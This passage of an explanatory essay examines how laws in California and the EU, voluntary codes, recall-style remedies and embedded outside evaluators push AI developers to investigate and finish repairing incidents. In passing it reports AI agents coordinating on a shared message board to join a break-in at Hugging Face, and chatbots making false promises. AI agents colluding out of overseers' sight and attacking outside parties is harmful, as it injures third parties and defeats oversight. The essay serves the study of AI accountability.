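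California imposes one indirect duty to repair. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents, and they must follow it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to finding the root cause of an incident and taking steps towards longer-term solutions. It commits to a retrospective, to record lessons and deal with unfinished actions, only "if needed". OpenAI wrote this duty for itself and can weaken it, but by law it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

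The law also protects employees who raise concerns, but mainly concerns about breaches of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer worried that an agent had asked an outside chatbot a question might well not be protected.

The public will also learn about incidents slowly. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and its first annual anonymised summary is due by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

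The EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents go further. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate without delay after reporting an incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* lists the reporting deadlines, the shortest of which applies to widespread infringements and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

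Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. A hurried prompt edit could have that effect, so a provider should save the old version before trying to contain the failure.

The EU has postponed its obligations for many high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI in certain products that other EU laws already regulate to 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duty in Article 73 therefore probably binds few companies at present, if any.

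A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the Commission wrote its draft guidance on Article 73 for providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate obligations under the Act, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, signatories must report a serious incident with the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the corrective actions. They must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

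Those updates are the closest AI law comes to tracking a fix until it is finished, but they leave open what counts as resolved. A company could treat a working filter as the resolution, send its final report, and leave the fault in the model. But it would also have had to name the root cause, which gives officials grounds to ask why the fault remains. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

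### Why a recall is different

Under American law, a vehicle maker that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator and the owners, then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price, at no charge to the owner. The maker must also report every quarter how many vehicles have been remedied, so the reports show whether a recall is still unfinished.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced two safety recalls on one day in autumn 2026, and one had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo still has to provide a remedy, whereas a company in the same position under California's reporting system for AI could file its short description and have nothing more to do.

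Containment is still needed alongside a recall. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, Fortune reported. Its cars kept running on city streets. The state could impose the freeway ban without waiting for anyone to find the cause.

The recall system would be hard to copy exactly for language models. A carmaker replacing faulty brake hoses can count the cars that have new ones. But a model may go from making false promises in one chat in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and someone has to decide whether that counts as a remedy. A regulator could ask for the failure rate before and after the change, measured on tests the model wasn't trained on. A recall can also end in a workaround, because a regulator may accept software that keeps a car away from a hazard but doesn't improve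 how the car handles it.

### Outsiders inside the labs

Outside investigators can check whether a company has finished its repairs if their agreement with the company allows it. In the first major outside investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research examined the run-up to the Hugging Face break-in and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. But they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and repaired the failure, Mission Local reported. Their investigation also covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

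Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, says that six METR staff now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

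Some restrictions are reasonable, since a report describing an unrepaired security hole would help attackers. But a delay can also keep a finding from the public until after the next model is out. As a simple safeguard, assessors could say how long the company held a report back and roughly what kind of material it removed.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners belong to a regulator that can order changes. METR's influence comes mostly from what it publishes. A 2024 California bill would have gone further by requiring annual outside audits of leading AI companies, but the governor vetoed it, and the law that replaced it left out the audits. Scott Wiener, who sponsored the vetoed bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

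### Pressures against finishing

When a lab moves 150 engineers from new features to repairs, its feature work slows immediately, while its rivals' does not. Anthropic distinguishes a company slowing its own work from an industry agreeing to slow down together, which it says needs a lawful mechanism that outsiders can verify. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development.

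Competition sometimes gives developers a reason to fix faults. When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, users complained, and they could have switched to another tool. But customers can respond only to faults they notice. Misbehaviour in a sealed test doesn't reduce a model's sales, so competition gives the developer little reason to fix the problem and some reason to move on quickly without fixing it.

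Investigating an incident can also create legal risk. A good investigation may find that a manager ignored a warning, which helps the engineers but could also help someone suing the company. Disclosure also brings scrutiny. After OpenAI described the break-in, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information get more scrutiny than those that don't.

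Compulsory reporting can also backfire. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, and no rule says how thorough those assessments must be, it has a reason to look less carefully. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for the assessments and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code of practice says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure companies but probably won't keep the report out of court. American aviation law goes further by barring the official accident investigators' report from lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue using other evidence, and a separate regulator can still ground the aircraft. This would be a sensible model for AI because it protects the report while preserving liability, which is also useful. The tribunal's ruling,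 for example, gave Air Canada more reason to care what its chatbot promised.

Blame is harder to remove by rule, and naming an owner for every fix can make it worse. If the shop's manager reprimands the owner of the refund repair each time it runs late, the owner will be tempted to close it early or record it as something smaller. A late repair often needs something only the manager can provide, such as two days of the engineer's time, so the manager should start by asking what is missing.
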